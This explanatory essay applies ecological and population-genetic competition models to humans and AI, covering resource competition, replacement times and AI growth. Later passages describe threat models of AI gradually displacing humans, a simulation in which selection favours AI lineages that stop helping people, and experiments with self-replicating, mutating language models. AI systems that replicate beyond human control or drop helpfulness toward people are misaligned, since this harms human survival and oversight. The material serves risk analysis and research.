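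An AI population limits itself more than it limits people if its growth mainly uses up things that other AI instances need. For example, an instance that occupies a specialised chip keeps another instance from running on it but takes no food from anyone. Similarly, if AI systems mostly do jobs that nobody did before, such as rereading every scan in a hospital's archive each night, additional instances reduce the value of other instances' work more than they reduce human wages. People compete mainly with each other where customers want a human. Chess players, for instance, still compete for prizes in human tournaments, although software plays far better than any of them.

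Such differences in work reduce ρ only to the extent that work limits the two populations. Comparative advantage in trade is therefore not a niche difference. Suppose an AI instance can write 100 reports or give 10 lessons a day, and a person can write one report or give one lesson. The AI is better at both, but it gives up ten reports for each lesson, whereas the person gives up only one. If the person gives a lesson in exchange for five of the AI's reports, both gain.

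Suppose a day's food costs as much as three reports. As the AI population grows, its data centres and power plants drive up the price of land, which raises the price of a day's food to six reports. The person still has a comparative advantage in teaching and still earns five times as much as without trade, but can no longer afford to eat. Comparative advantage determines who should do which work for a given number of people and AI instances, whereas a niche difference determines how each population's growth responds when those numbers change. *Diversification under Global Competition* (2026) notes that the same distinction applies to trees, since two species that specialise in different nutrients still compete for water, sunlight and space.

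Trade could protect people in other ways. They might own the land and collect the higher rent, or AI might make farming so productive that food gets cheaper. Either would reduce the harm that each additional AI instance does to human population growth, but comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that either will happen.

Policies can also be equalising or stabilising. A fixed tax on computing power would be equalising, because it would lower the number of AI instances that the economy can support and so reduce AI's fitness advantage. If people and AI needed exactly the same things, a tax that left AI with any advantage would only delay the decline of the human population. Reserving enough farmland and energy for people would be stabilising, because it would let a small human population grow however many AI instances there were, as long as someone could enforce the rule.

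## Competition for limiting resources, and whether humans and AI need the same ones

The competition coefficients in the Lotka–Volterra equations don't explain why one population slows another's growth. Tilman (1980) argued in *Resources* that this makes the equations better at describing competition than at predicting it. He started instead from what organisms consume. His approach, resource-ratio theory, predicts the winner from measurements of each species growing alone, which largely answers the charge that the exclusion principle is circular.

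In this theory, a resource is anything that a population consumes and that, over some range, makes the population grow faster when there is more of it. Nitrate is a resource for algae, but temperature isn't, because algae don't use it up.

### The lowest R* wins

Reproduction usually speeds up as a resource becomes more plentiful, then levels off. If R is the amount of the resource, a common formula for the growth rate per member is

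g × R/(h + R) − m.

Here g is the maximum rate of reproduction and m is the death rate. The half-saturation constant, h, is the amount of resource at which reproduction runs at half its maximum, so a population with a small h does well on little. Setting the formula to zero gives the level at which births just replace deaths:

R* = h × m/(g − m).

A small population in a tank full of food grows until it has eaten the food down to R*, the level at which the population stops growing. A rival with a lower R* can still grow at that level, and it eats the food down further, until the first population can no longer replace its losses.

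Suppose A has a g of 1.0 per day and an h of 10 milligrams of food per litre, B has a g of 0.5 and an h of 1, and both have a death rate of 0.1 per day. A's R* is 10 × 0.1/0.9, or 1.1 milligrams per litre, and B's is 1 × 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. When food is plentiful, A grows more than twice as fast as B. But once B has drawn the food down to 0.25 milligrams per litre, A shrinks by about 7% a day and eventually dies out.

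A would win if both populations died faster. At a death rate of 0.45 per day, R* is 8.2 for A and 9 for B, because B's births can barely keep up with such losses. Extra food doesn't change the winner. With ten times the supply, the winning population is larger but still eats the food down to the same R*.

Hansen and Hubbell tested the rule on bacteria in 1980. They grew two species in a chemostat, a vessel in which fresh medium constantly flows in and old medium flows out. The outflow carries cells away, so it acts as a death rate. The species competed for the amino acid tryptophan. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* had a slightly higher maximum growth rate than *Escherichia coli*, but its half-saturation constant was about a hundred times as high. Its R* was therefore 22 micrograms per litre, against 0.24 for *E. coli*, and *E. coli* won as predicted. Hansen and Hubbell also used an antibiotic to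 slow one of two *E. coli* strains until both had about the same R*, and the strains then coexisted, as the theory also predicted.

### Two resources

If two populations consume two resources, the outcome depends on which resource limits each population. Tilman draws a graph with the amount of one resource on each axis. Each species has a zero-growth line, marking the combinations at which its births equal its deaths. Some resources are substitutable, so a population can live on either alone, as many animals can with different foods. Others are essential, so a population needs both. For essential resources the line is often L-shaped, with its corner at the two R* values, because extra silicate doesn't help an alga grow if it lacks phosphate.

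A species whose line lies entirely inside the other's can live on less and always wins. If the lines cross, both species can survive, as in the Lotka–Volterra model, but only under two conditions.

For stable coexistence, each species must consume proportionately more of whichever of the two resources more limits its own growth, which creates a niche difference between them. The environment must also supply the resources in suitable proportions. On the graph, each species has a consumption vector, an arrow whose slope shows the proportions in which it uses up the two resources. The supply point, which marks how much of each resource there would be without consumers, must lie between the two consumption vectors extended backwards from the crossing point.

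If the consumption pattern is reversed, whichever population starts ahead usually wins. Tilman calls it hoarding when a species consumes more than it needs of a resource that limits its rival. Hoarding can eliminate a rival that would otherwise have survived.

Tilman's 1977 experiments used two diatoms, algae with glassy shells made from silicate. *Asterionella formosa* has the lower R* for phosphate, and *Cyclotella meneghiniana* has the lower R* for silicate. *Asterionella* uses about 90 units of silicate per unit of phosphate, and *Cyclotella* about 6. The theory predicts that *Asterionella* wins if the supply ratio of silicate to phosphate is above about 90, *Cyclotella* wins if it is below about 6, and both survive in between. The cultures mostly behaved as predicted.

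Later tests gave similar results. Tilman (1981), in *Tests of Resource Competition Theory Using Four Species of Lake Michigan Algae*, tested every pair of four species and found that the outcomes "often agreed" with the predictions. *Competition and nutrient kinetics along a temperature gradient* reports experiments with *Asterionella* and another diatom, *Synedra ulna*, at 8 to 24 °C. Measurements of how each species used silicate correctly predicted that *Asterionella* would win below 20 °C and *Synedra* above it. A species' R* therefore depends on its environment.

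Researchers disagree about how often the rule holds. A 2005 review by Miller and colleagues counted eight experimental papers that supported the R* concept and five that didn't. Wilson and colleagues re-examined the same 13 papers in _Is There Really Insufficient Support for Tilman's R* Concept?_ (2007) and concluded that 12 supported it and that the other did not meet the conditions for a proper test. Miller, Burns and colleagues replied in _Evaluating support for the resource-ratio hypothesis_ (2007) that their main conclusions had been different. They had searched 1,333 papers that cited Tilman's work and found few well-designed tests. Most of these supported the theory, but most were also done in laboratories or small artificial ecosystems, with freshwater algae and plants. There were too few tests of the predictions about supply and consumption rates to draw general conclusions.

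The theory is thus well supported for microbes that share a well-mixed pool of nutrients. The evidence is weaker where one competitor can get to a resource before the other, as when a tall tree shades the grass below. Property rights make the theory hard to apply to people for a similar reason, because the owner of a field can keep others from using it.

### What people and AI each need

Chips and electricity are essential resources for an AI population, since neither can replace the other. People need food and water, and they use electricity, land and machinery to produce and distribute them.

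| Resource | Use by AI | Use by people | Overlap today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Running and cooling chips | Homes, industry, transport, farming | Small worldwide, large near some data centres |
| Chips | Every computation | Phones, cars, machines | Some, but people can live without chips |
| Land | Data centres, power plants, mines | Food, housing, industry | Very small |
| Water | Cooling, power plants, chip factories | Drinking, farming, industry | Small, except in dry places |
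| Capital | Data centres, chip factories | Homes, farms, factories | Direct, since investors can fund either |
| Food | None | Survival | None, except through land, water and energy |

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, and the International Energy Agency projects about 950 TWh for 2030. These figures include uses other than AI, such as streaming video and storing email. The world uses roughly 30,000 TWh of electricity a year, so data centres used about 1.6% of it in 2025.

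The food people eat contains much more energy than data centres use. If 8.2 billion people each eat 2,300 kilocalories a day, their food contains about 8,000 TWh a year. Data centres used 6% of that in 2025 and are projected to use 12% in 2030. People can't use electricity as food, so the comparison matters only if producing electricity takes away something that farmers need.

Land is the clearest example. A solar farm in a sunny region produces about 10 watts per square metre, averaged over the year. An AI chip that draws a kilowatt, including its cooling, therefore needs about 100 square metres of solar farm. The world has about 48 million square kilometres of cropland and pasture, or about 5,900 square metres per person. If farmland limited human numbers, almost 60 of these chips would use as much land as one person. If each chip counts as one AI instance, the competition coefficient would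 be about 0.017. This is only a rough estimate for one resource, and a chip powered by a nuclear plant would need much less land.

Solar farms large enough to power all the data centres projected for 2030 would cover about 11,000 square kilometres, equal to 0.02% of the world's farmland. The area would equal a tenth of the world's farmland if data centres used about 440 times as much electricity as projected for 2030. If their electricity use kept doubling about every five years, as the projection implies, it would reach that level in the 2070s. Even then, builders could put many of the panels in deserts.

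AI and people already compete for electricity in some regions. PJM, which runs the power grid for an area stretching from New Jersey to Illinois, holds auctions that set how much power plants are paid to be available. The price rose from $29 per megawatt-day for 2024/25 to $270 for 2025/26, partly because of demand from new data centres. A resource can become much more expensive for people in one region even while AI uses only a small fraction of the world's supply.

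### Scarce computing and paid work

A shortage of chips could keep AI from using up what people need. Resource-ratio theory predicts that both populations survive if AI runs out of chips while enough land, water and energy remain to support some people. If factories keep making more chips, however, the supply point moves, and AI can grow until it is limited by land, water or energy, which people also need.

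The economics writer Noah Smith relies on a similar limit in his argument about jobs, *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He accepts that AI may one day be better than people at every task. But AI work uses computing power, which will always be finite, and human work uses none. In his example, a gigaflop (a measure of computing speed) can produce $1,000 of value by handling a doctor's appointment or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 per appointment. Using the AI as a doctor would mean giving up $2,000 to gain $1,000, so the human should take the appointment even though the AI is five times as good at it.

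The example depends on what the next best use of computing is worth. Suppose there are so many chips that the remaining engineering work is worth only $500 per gigaflop. The patient would then choose the AI, because an AI appointment is worth $500 more than it costs, while a human appointment is worth only $200 even if the doctor works for free.

Smith answers this kind of objection by arguing that abundant AI makes society richer, which raises demand and keeps the best uses of computing valuable. He may be right, but that is a prediction about what people will want to buy, and it doesn't follow from comparative advantage. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that comparative advantage does not determine wages or the number of jobs. In some economic models, full automation drives wages down to the cost of the computing that could do the same work.

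Smith makes an exception for the case where people could create more computing simply by using more energy. In that case, he writes, it could make economic sense to starve human beings to produce more AI. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AGI will not make labor worthless* makes the same point about physical resources in general. If an AI can do a person's work with fewer resources than it takes to keep the person alive and productive, it would be more profitable to use those resources for AI.

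In this case, energy would limit both populations, and the theory predicts that only the one with the lower R* survives. Producing more energy would not change the result, just as extra food didn't save the losing population in the tank. Whether humans and AI are limited by different resources therefore matters more for human survival than the total amount of wealth or energy.

Smith doubts that energy will become the only limit. He cites Rock's law, which says that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Since energy prices have changed little, he infers that something other than energy must be limiting chip production. This supports his claim that energy isn't the main constraint today, but it doesn't show that computing will stay scarce, because newer factories, though more expensive, have produced far more computing per dollar.

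The other constraints could also disappear. Chip factories depend on specialised machines and skilled workers, and AI systems might learn to build the machines and do the work. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) lists robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing among the developments that would help end AI's dependence on people. Such robots would also bring Smith's exception closer, because energy, land and minerals would then make up more of the inputs to computing.

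### Moving to energy in space

Some writers expect AI to move to resources that people don't use. In *The Limits to AIs*, the chemist Ugo Bardi expects people and AI to compete at first for land, which people need to grow food and AI needs for solar panels. Later, most AI systems would run on satellites with their own panels.

A panel in space can receive 1,360 watts of sunlight per square metre without interruption. Bardi estimates that the best sites on Earth average about 200 watts, and that the practical advantage of space is ten to fifteen times. The total supply is also far larger, since only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light reaches Earth. Satellites would still need minerals, protection from radiation and a way to get rid of waste heat.

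Bardi compares the resulting boundary to a treeline on a mountain, where trees give way to grass. He estimates that 30% to 40% of the Earth's ice-free land is poor for solar power but decent for people. Solar developers would prefer deserts, where few people live, and AI might have little reason to expand into forests and river valleys.

One weakness of the comparison is that trees can't grow above the treeline, whereas solar panels still work in cloudy regions, as Bardi acknowledges. A better source of energy elsewhere would not by itself keep builders from using a worse one. They would leave farmland alone only if panels there earned less than they cost, or if the builders had so little capital that they spent all of it in space. Building in space might also become practical only after AI had taken over much of the land.

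Bardi expects AI to mine most of Earth's remaining minerals, leaving people to recycle what is left of today's civilisation. People would survive in their own territory, but with less technology, and their numbers would fall as well as their share of the total.

### Being priced out

People can lose access to a resource before it runs out. A species in a lake starves when too little of a nutrient is left, but people who depend on a market can starve near a full warehouse if they can't afford what is in it. The market counterpart of R* is the highest price at which a population can still maintain itself, and the population that can pay more has the advantage.

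Suppose it takes 10 kilowatt-hours of energy a day to grow and deliver one person's food, and the person can spend $20 a day on that energy, so they can pay up to $2 per kilowatt-hour. An AI instance uses 24 kilowatt-hours a day and earns $96 a day after costs other than energy, so its owner can pay up to $4 per kilowatt-hour. If owners can keep adding equally profitable instances, they will bid the price up towards $4. Once the price passes $2, the person can no longer buy enough food, even if power plants are producing more energy than ever.

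Scarce chips would protect the person if owners ran out of them before the price reached $2. Falling profits would too. If each additional instance earned less than the last, owners would stop adding them once a new one earned too little to pay for its energy, which at a price of $2 means less than $48 a day.

Smith gives two real examples of people losing out in this way. Large farms use most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves households in the area short. In India, growing crops for sale is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in the late 1800s. In both cases, he argues, markets directed local resources to richer people far away.

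Even without violence, people can therefore become worse off than they were before AI. In Mohseni's model, people who refuse a deal with AI don't return to the world before AI, because they may already have lost land, energy and materials in competition with it. They might accept a bad deal because refusing would be worse.

When Smith reposted his essay on his blog two years later, he stressed that laws are needed to keep data centres from taking too much land and energy. Such a limit would have the same stabilising effect as reserving farmland and energy for people. Smith thinks most governments would step in if human lives were at stake. But the Indian famine he mentions happened under a colonial government that the people who starved could not vote out. His safeguard therefore depends on people keeping political power even if they lose economic power.

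## How long replacement takes for a given advantage

Competition models are mainly used to predict which population wins. Geneticists have studied how long replacement takes more closely, because they can measure the spread of a gene variant in ancient bones, bacterial cultures and samples from patients.

### The selection coefficient and the log-odds

Suppose a population contains two types, A and B, and A leaves 1 + s offspring for every one that B leaves, where s, the selection coefficient, is A's relative reproductive advantage per generation. If A's share of the population is x, its odds are x/(1 − x), the number of As for each B. Each generation multiplies the odds by 1 + s, so their logarithm (the log-odds) rises by ln(1 + s), which is very close to s when s is small. This is the earlier formula for the ratio of two populations, with time counted in generations.

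Krug (2018), in *Population Genetics and Evolution*, writes the same rule as a rate of change:

dx/dt = s × x × (1 − x).

If s is 10%, A gains 2.5 percentage points per generation when its share is 50%, but only 0.1 points when its share is 1%. The number of generations that A needs to get from share p to share q is

t = (1/s) × [ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(p/(1 − p))].

From 1% to 99%, the part in square brackets is 9.19.

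| Advantage per generation (s) | Generations from 1% to 99% | Years, at 25 per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,190 | 230,000 |
| 1% | 919 | 23,000 |
| 10% | 92 | 2,300 |
| 100% | 9 | 230 |

The last row depends on the timing of births, which are continuous in Krug's model. If all members instead reproduce at once and A leaves twice as many offspring, the log-odds rise by only ln 2, or 0.69, per generation, and replacement takes 13 generations, or about 330 years.

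For humans, replacement within centuries or millennia therefore requires a fairly large advantage. It takes less than 10,000 years only if s is above 2.3%, and less than 1,000 years only if s is above 23%. With an advantage of 1%, it takes tens of thousands of years. If generations lasted three months, which is Lo and Zhao's lower estimate for AI, every time in the table would be one hundredth as long.

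These are times for a change in share. In Krug's model B's numbers fall too, because the total population stays constant.

### Why most newcomers die out

A new gene variant starts as a single copy, far below 1%, and usually disappears by chance even if it is beneficial. If an individual has 1.01 offspring on average and the number varies randomly (following a Poisson distribution), there is a 36% chance that it has none. Let u be the chance that a newcomer's line survives permanently. The line dies out only if the line of every one of its offspring does, which gives

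1 − u = e^(−(1 + s)u).

For a small advantage s, the probability that a new variant survives is u ≈ 2s. The British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane showed this in 1927. With an advantage of 1%, about 98 out of 100 new variants die out.

*Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives a more general version, 2s divided by the variance in the number of offspring. Newcomers therefore have a lower chance in populations where a few members have most of the offspring. In Krug's model the variance is 2, so the chance is s instead of 2s. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* tested Haldane's rule by simulating a population of 250,000, 200,000 times for each value of s. The results matched 2s when s was small and fell below it for larger s, as they must, because a probability can't exceed 1.

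Chance matters much less once a variant has spread a little. With s = 1%, the probability that 230 copies all die out is about 1%. But waiting for a variant to get that far can take longer than the replacement itself. In a population of 10,000 where one birth in a million produces a particular beneficial mutation, the mutation appears once every 100 generations, and each time it has a 1 in 50 chance of surviving. The average wait for one that survives is 5,000 generations, while spreading from 1% to 99% of the population takes 919.

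Geneticists say that a type reaches fixation when it makes up the whole population. Krug gives the time from a single copy to all but one member of a population of size N as

2 × ln(N − 1)/s.

With s = 1%, replacement takes about 2,800 generations in a population of a million and 4,600 in a population of eight billion, so population size has a fairly small effect. In the population of a million, A spends a third of the time going from one copy to 1%, a third going from 1% to 99%, and a third going from 99% to 100%. *Logarithmic scaling of selective sweep curves* (2026) shows that as populations get very large, the period when both types are common becomes negligible compared with the periods when one is rare.

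Krug's formula somewhat overstates the time, because the lines that survive are usually those that happened to grow quickly at first. A calculation in *Fixation Probability for Competing Selective Sweeps* (2008) implies that this early luck shortens the rise by about ln(1/s)/s generations, or 460 generations when s is 1%.

### Replacement without any advantage

Even if s is zero, one type eventually replaces the other through drift, the random differences in births and deaths that keep changing their shares. If n of the N members belong to type A, its chance of taking over is n/N. Replacement takes on the order of N generations. At 25 years per generation, that is 250,000 years for 10,000 people and 2,500 years for 100. Some researchers have proposed that drift alone could explain the disappearance of the Neanderthals.

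The Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura derived a formula for the chance that a single newcomer takes over, which covers both drift and selection. In the form given by *Evolution in random fitness landscapes* (2007), it is

(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

A single newcomer with a 1% advantage (s = 1%) has about a 2% chance of taking over a population of 10,000, 200 times the chance of a neutral newcomer. In a population of 100, its chance is 2.3%, about twice that of a neutral newcomer.

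A small population can end up with the worse type by chance. If A and B each make up half of a population of 100 and A has a 1% advantage, B wins 38% of the time in Krug's model. In a population of 10,000, B practically never wins. Selection generally outweighs chance when the advantage, s, is much larger than 1/N, where N is the population size.

### Rival favoured types in Lenski's bacteria

Geneticists call the spread of a favoured type through a population a selective sweep. A sweep slows or fails if a better type appears before the sweep is complete. Suppose type A has a 1% advantage over the original type, and type C then appears with a 2% advantage. A and C both spread while the original type is common. Once C is common, A's share of the population shrinks by about 1% per generation, even though A is still better than the original type.

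Good mutations can slow each other's spread, especially in asexual populations, where two that arise in different individuals can't combine in one descendant. McDonald (2019), in *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, calls this slowdown clonal interference.

The best-known example comes from the biologist Richard Lenski, who founded 12 populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* in 1988. As he describes in *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, his laboratory moves 1% of each population into fresh medium every day, and the bacteria grow back a hundredfold, which takes about 6.7 generations. According to *Bacterial evolution during human infection*, the experiment had passed 75,000 generations by 2021. The same number of human generations would take almost 1.9 million years.

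Krug compares the length of a sweep with the average wait for the next beneficial mutation that survives drift. If U is the rate of beneficial mutations per individual and generation, the first is longer than the second by a factor of

2 × N × U × ln N.

For Lenski's populations, with about 33 million cells and 1.7 beneficial mutations per million cells per generation, the factor is about 2,000. Sweeps should therefore overlap constantly, and genetic analysis of the first 60,000 generations confirmed that they do. *Competition and fixation of cohorts of adaptive mutations under Fisher geometrical model* describes how researchers followed 42 mutations in one of the populations. Lineages carrying several mutations competed with each other, and sets of mutations reached fixation together.

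When a favoured type does take over, the formulas predict the speed of its spread fairly well. *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* cites an *E. coli* mutation with an advantage of about 1.4% that reached 97% to 100% of the population in 2,000 generations. In a population of 33 million, the log-odds formula predicts that a mutation with this advantage would take about 1,500 generations to spread from a single cell to 97%. *Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations* states that beneficial mutations, once established, often spread at almost exactly the rate theory predicts.

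However, Krug notes that the bacteria's fitness gains slow over time, which biologists attribute to new mutations bringing smaller benefits as the population adapts. Extrapolating from the early sweeps would therefore overestimate the speed of later ones.

### Changing conditions and the lactase gene

Most mammals stop producing lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar, after weaning. Many human adults carry a gene variant that lets them continue producing it. Burger, Link and colleagues (2020), in *Low Prevalence of Lactase Persistence in Bronze Age Europe*, looked for this variant in people who died in a battle in northern Germany about 3,200 years ago. They found it in 2 of 26 gene copies, compared with 144 of 192 in a modern sample of people with northern and western European ancestry.

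The variant's log-odds rose from −2.5 to 1.1 over about 130 generations, which implies an advantage of about 2.8% per generation. Burger and colleagues estimate s at 6%, but that is for a person with two copies of the variant, and one copy gives about half that advantage. At 2.8% per generation, the variant takes about 330 generations, or 8,300 years, to go from 1% to 99%. The estimate is uncertain because the ancient sample is small. Its 90% interval for the variant's share, 0.9% to 23.5%, implies an advantage of 1.8% to 4.5% per generation.

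Other estimates vary more. *Distinguishing between Selective Sweeps* puts s at 2.5%, with a range of 0.3% to 19%, so the slowest replacement in that range would take about 60 times as long as the fastest. In *Impact of Selection and Demography on the Diffusion of Lactase Persistence*, simulations that include the history of Europe's populations give averages of 0.8% to 1.8%. Migration can raise a variant's share in a region even if its carriers don't have more children, so ignoring migration can inflate the estimated advantage.

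The advantage also seems to have faded. *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele* reports that 72% of people in a medieval German sample could digest milk as adults, compared with 71% to 80% in Germany and Austria today. If the variant had kept an advantage of 2.8% per generation since AD 1200, the figure today would be about 90%. *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson, 2026) finds strong selection only until about 100 generations ago. This is hard to reconcile with Burger and colleagues' conclusion that selection continued over the last 3,000 years.

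Such changes may have occurred because the benefit depended on hardship. Evershed, Davey-Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe*, propose that people without the variant also drank milk, and that this harmed them mainly during famines or when they were exposed to more disease. Indicators of these conditions explained the spread of the variant better than the amount of milk people used.

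Sometimes an advantage reverses. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people. One variant of the gene *TYK2* rose from almost 0% to about 9% between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3%. People with two copies are very vulnerable to tuberculosis, and the reversal may reflect changes in which diseases were common.

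Akbari and colleagues found 479 places in the genome with strong evidence of selection. The median s was 0.86%, again for two copies, so the log-odds changed by about 0.0043 per generation. At that rate, going from 1% to 99% takes 2,100 generations, or about 62,000 years if a generation is 29 years, as they assume. If so many variants had kept such advantages for tens of thousands of years, human populations should now differ completely at many places in the genome, but they do at only a handful. Akbari and colleagues infer that the advantages were probably not constant, though selection may also have become stronger in the last 10,000 years.

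### Successive variants of SARS-CoV-2

Variants of the virus that causes COVID-19 have replaced one another in some of the fastest replacements on record. *The Spread of SARS-CoV-2 Variant Omicron* estimates the factor by which the ratio of each new variant to the old one grew per week in the UK and Denmark. Dividing the logarithm of this factor by seven gives the advantage per day.

| Replacement | Country | Weekly growth of the ratio | Advantage per day | Days from 1% to 99% |
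|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha over earlier strains | UK | 2.7-fold | 14% | 65 |
| Alpha over earlier strains | Denmark | 2.0-fold | 10% | 93 |
| Delta over Alpha | UK | 3.2-fold | 17% | 55 |
| Delta over Alpha | Denmark | 4.2-fold | 21% | 45 |
| Omicron over Delta | UK | 8.1-fold | 30% | 31 |
| Omicron over Delta | Denmark | 10.2-fold | 33% | 28 |

The times in the last column assume that the advantage stays constant. *The rapid replacement of the Delta variant by Omicron (B.1.1.529) in England* (Paton, Overton and Ward, 2022) found that Omicron's advantage roughly halved in mid-December 2021. Before that, Omicron had replaced Delta 16% faster among people with at least two vaccine doses, which suggests that part of its advantage came from evading vaccines. The number of Delta cases also fell, halving every 5.8 days before Christmas.

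Human behaviour also affects the advantage. According to *Selection for infectivity profiles in slow and fast epidemics*, a variant that infects more people per case, but takes just as long to infect them, gains ground faster when transmission is high. *The Canadian VirusSeq Data Portal and Duotang* notes that selection on variants changed after British Columbia introduced restrictions in March 2021.

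A variant's advantage can also shrink because the variant itself becomes common. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of adapting pathogens and host immunity* (2024) models a variant to which people become immune as it spreads. Its share follows an S-shaped curve but levels off at a ceiling below 100%. Suppose a variant starts at 1% with an advantage of 10% per day and has a ceiling of 50%. After 30 days its share is about 15%, compared with 17% for an otherwise identical variant with no ceiling, so early data would hardly distinguish them. After 92 days the variant with no ceiling has reached 99%, while the other has levelled off just below 50%.

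*Replacement dynamics and the pathogenesis of the Alpha, Delta and Omicron variants* reports that a variant called Delta Plus similarly grew exponentially at first but levelled off at around 14% of sequenced cases.

Early estimates of an advantage can also be far too low. *Inferring effects of mutations on SARS-CoV-2 transmission from genomic surveillance data* reconstructs what researchers could have inferred about Alpha's new mutations as the data came in. The estimated selection coefficient was around 15% when British health officials first labelled Alpha a variant of interest, and around 45% when they declared it a variant of concern. Since replacement time is inversely proportional to s, the predicted replacement time would have been three times as long with the first estimate as with the second.

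## Growth, generations and inheritance in AI populations

Applying these formulas to AI requires knowing how fast an AI population can grow, how long its generations last and what each generation inherits from the one before. AI differs from viruses, bacteria and people in all three, and not all of these differences speed up replacement.

### Growth in numbers

Since Lo and Zhao measure the AI population in computing power, cheap copying alone does not make it grow.

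Suppose there is one AI instance for every 1,000 people, the human population stays constant and the AI population doubles every year. To reach 1,000 instances per person, the ratio has to grow by a factor of a million, which takes about 20 doublings, or 20 years. If one group of people had a 1% advantage per generation over another, the same change in their ratio would take ln(1,000,000)/0.01, or about 1,380 generations. At 25 years per generation, that is about 34,500 years.

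After the 20 years, humans have gone from 99.9% of the combined population to 0.1% without any decline in numbers.

Twenty doublings would be hard to achieve, however. In a world of 8.2 billion people, the AI population would have to grow from 8.2 million instances to 8.2 trillion. If each instance ran on a chip that drew a kilowatt, including cooling, the final population would need about 2,400 times as much electricity as the world uses today. To supply it, solar farms that produce 10 watts per square metre would have to cover more than the Earth's surface, oceans included. On Earth, the doubling could therefore continue that long only if each instance came to need much less energy.

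The AI population's growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of data centres' electricity use, the share of that electricity that runs AI, and the computing that chips perform per kilowatt-hour. The International Energy Agency projects that data centres will use almost twice as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025, which is a growth rate of about 0.13 per year. For the AI population to double every year, a rate of 0.69, operators would also have to get about 75% more AI computing out of each kilowatt-hour every year. The share that runs AI can't exceed 100%, so better chips would eventually have to supply all of this improvement. If only electricity use grew, at the projected rate, the million-fold change would take about 100 years instead of 20.

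Some companies report how many AI agents they run at once. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's report of roughly 10,000 agents that worked in parallel on the Navier–Stokes problem, a mathematical problem about fluid flow, in September 2026. An OpenAI test of its models' abilities in the same year involved about 1,200 agents. Each number covers a single project, so neither measures the whole AI population.

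A single lineage can spread much faster than the whole AI population can grow, because it can take over chips that already exist. If a company moves all its chips to a new model within a week, the old lineage disappears from its data centres, although the company's AI population hasn't grown. The old lineage shrinks in number as well as in share.

### Generation time

If each AI generation lasts three months to a year, 25 to 120 of them pass in one human generation. Replacement can still be slow if the replacing population has only a small advantage.

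Lo and Zhao derive a minimum for the average time that a rare type needs to catch up with a common one:

ln(1/z)/(M × d) human generations.

Here z is the starting ratio of the rare type to the common type, M is the number of AI generations per human generation, and d is the difference between the two types' average growth rates per AI generation. If z is 1/1,000 and d is 0.01, the rare type needs at least 691 AI generations. That is about 6 human generations if M is 120, and 28 if M is 25.

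Lo and Zhao also simulate what happens when people stop controlling which AI systems replicate. In their model, an AI instance can either help people, which reduces its own replication, or devote itself entirely to replicating. Lineages differ in how often their instances help. At first, people penalise unhelpful behaviour, so helpful lineages dominate. People then remove the penalties. In the long run, selection reduces the proportion of helpful behaviour to 0.48, 0.38 or 0.20, depending on the assumptions. But with 50 AI generations per human generation (M = 50), the proportion still averages at least 0.87 during the first human generation. The median time to come within 0.05 of the final value ranges from 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human generations. At 25 years per human generation, that is roughly 300 to 1,100 years.

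In the case that ends at 0.20, the human population needs a proportion above one third to survive. People could therefore see mostly helpful behaviour for a lifetime while selection slowly moved the proportion towards a fatal level. The numbers are only illustrative, because Lo and Zhao chose the inputs rather than measuring them. The simulation also assumes that each lineage's behaviour stays the same across generations, which is doubtful for AI.

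### Copies, errors and evolution

Selection can act only on differences that offspring inherit. Exact copies of a model's file have no such differences, so copying alone makes a population grow but not evolve. Selection can still favor some existing models over others, as when customers abandon one for another, but it stops once only one model remains.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) tested whether language models can also replicate with errors that their offspring inherit. The simplest design uses a tiny model with about 1.2 million weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The model writes out a short program, which runs in a sealed-off computing environment, builds a new model and trains it to write out the same program. The program works like a genome because it both directs how the offspring is built and is passed on to it. The model picks each character partly at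 random, so it sometimes makes mistakes, which are the mutations.

Hintze followed one lineage for three generations, with 20 offspring in each. In every generation, 14 or 15 of the 20 were exact copies. None of the others could reproduce, because almost any change to such a short program breaks it. Hintze then added comments, text that the computer ignores. One offspring had a harmless mistake in a comment, and all 20 of its own offspring inherited it.

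Selection also improved a deliberately poor replicator, which at first produced exact copies only 5.5% of the time. In a population of 100 members with equal computing budgets, that rate rose to 92% within 16 generations. By then, all 88 members that could still reproduce had inherited the same two mutations.

In another experiment, Hintze selected only for replication speed. A mutant that barely trained its offspring took 99 of the 100 places for parents, but those offspring could not reproduce, so the population died out in the next generation.

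One lineage adapted to a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. It reached a perfect score after 107 steps, which took 1.25 hours on a single graphics chip. It succeeded because its program made random changes mainly in the part that controlled the game. Parts of a program that selection did not act on tended to deteriorate. Another lineage carried 100 facts that had no effect on its success, and after 300 steps, 26 of them contained errors.

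Hintze also let models pass on their weights directly, with small random changes, which makes training unnecessary. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations, but average scores in the block game rose only from 50% to between 57% and 60%. At the highest rate, most populations died out, and 12 others stopped mutating because a mutation had disabled the line of the program that changes the weights. A model that copies itself exactly does well in the short run, since none of its offspring is defective, but it can't adapt any further. Hintze concludes that this kind of evolution may limit itself, because a computer program, unlike an organism, can reduce its mutation rate to zero.

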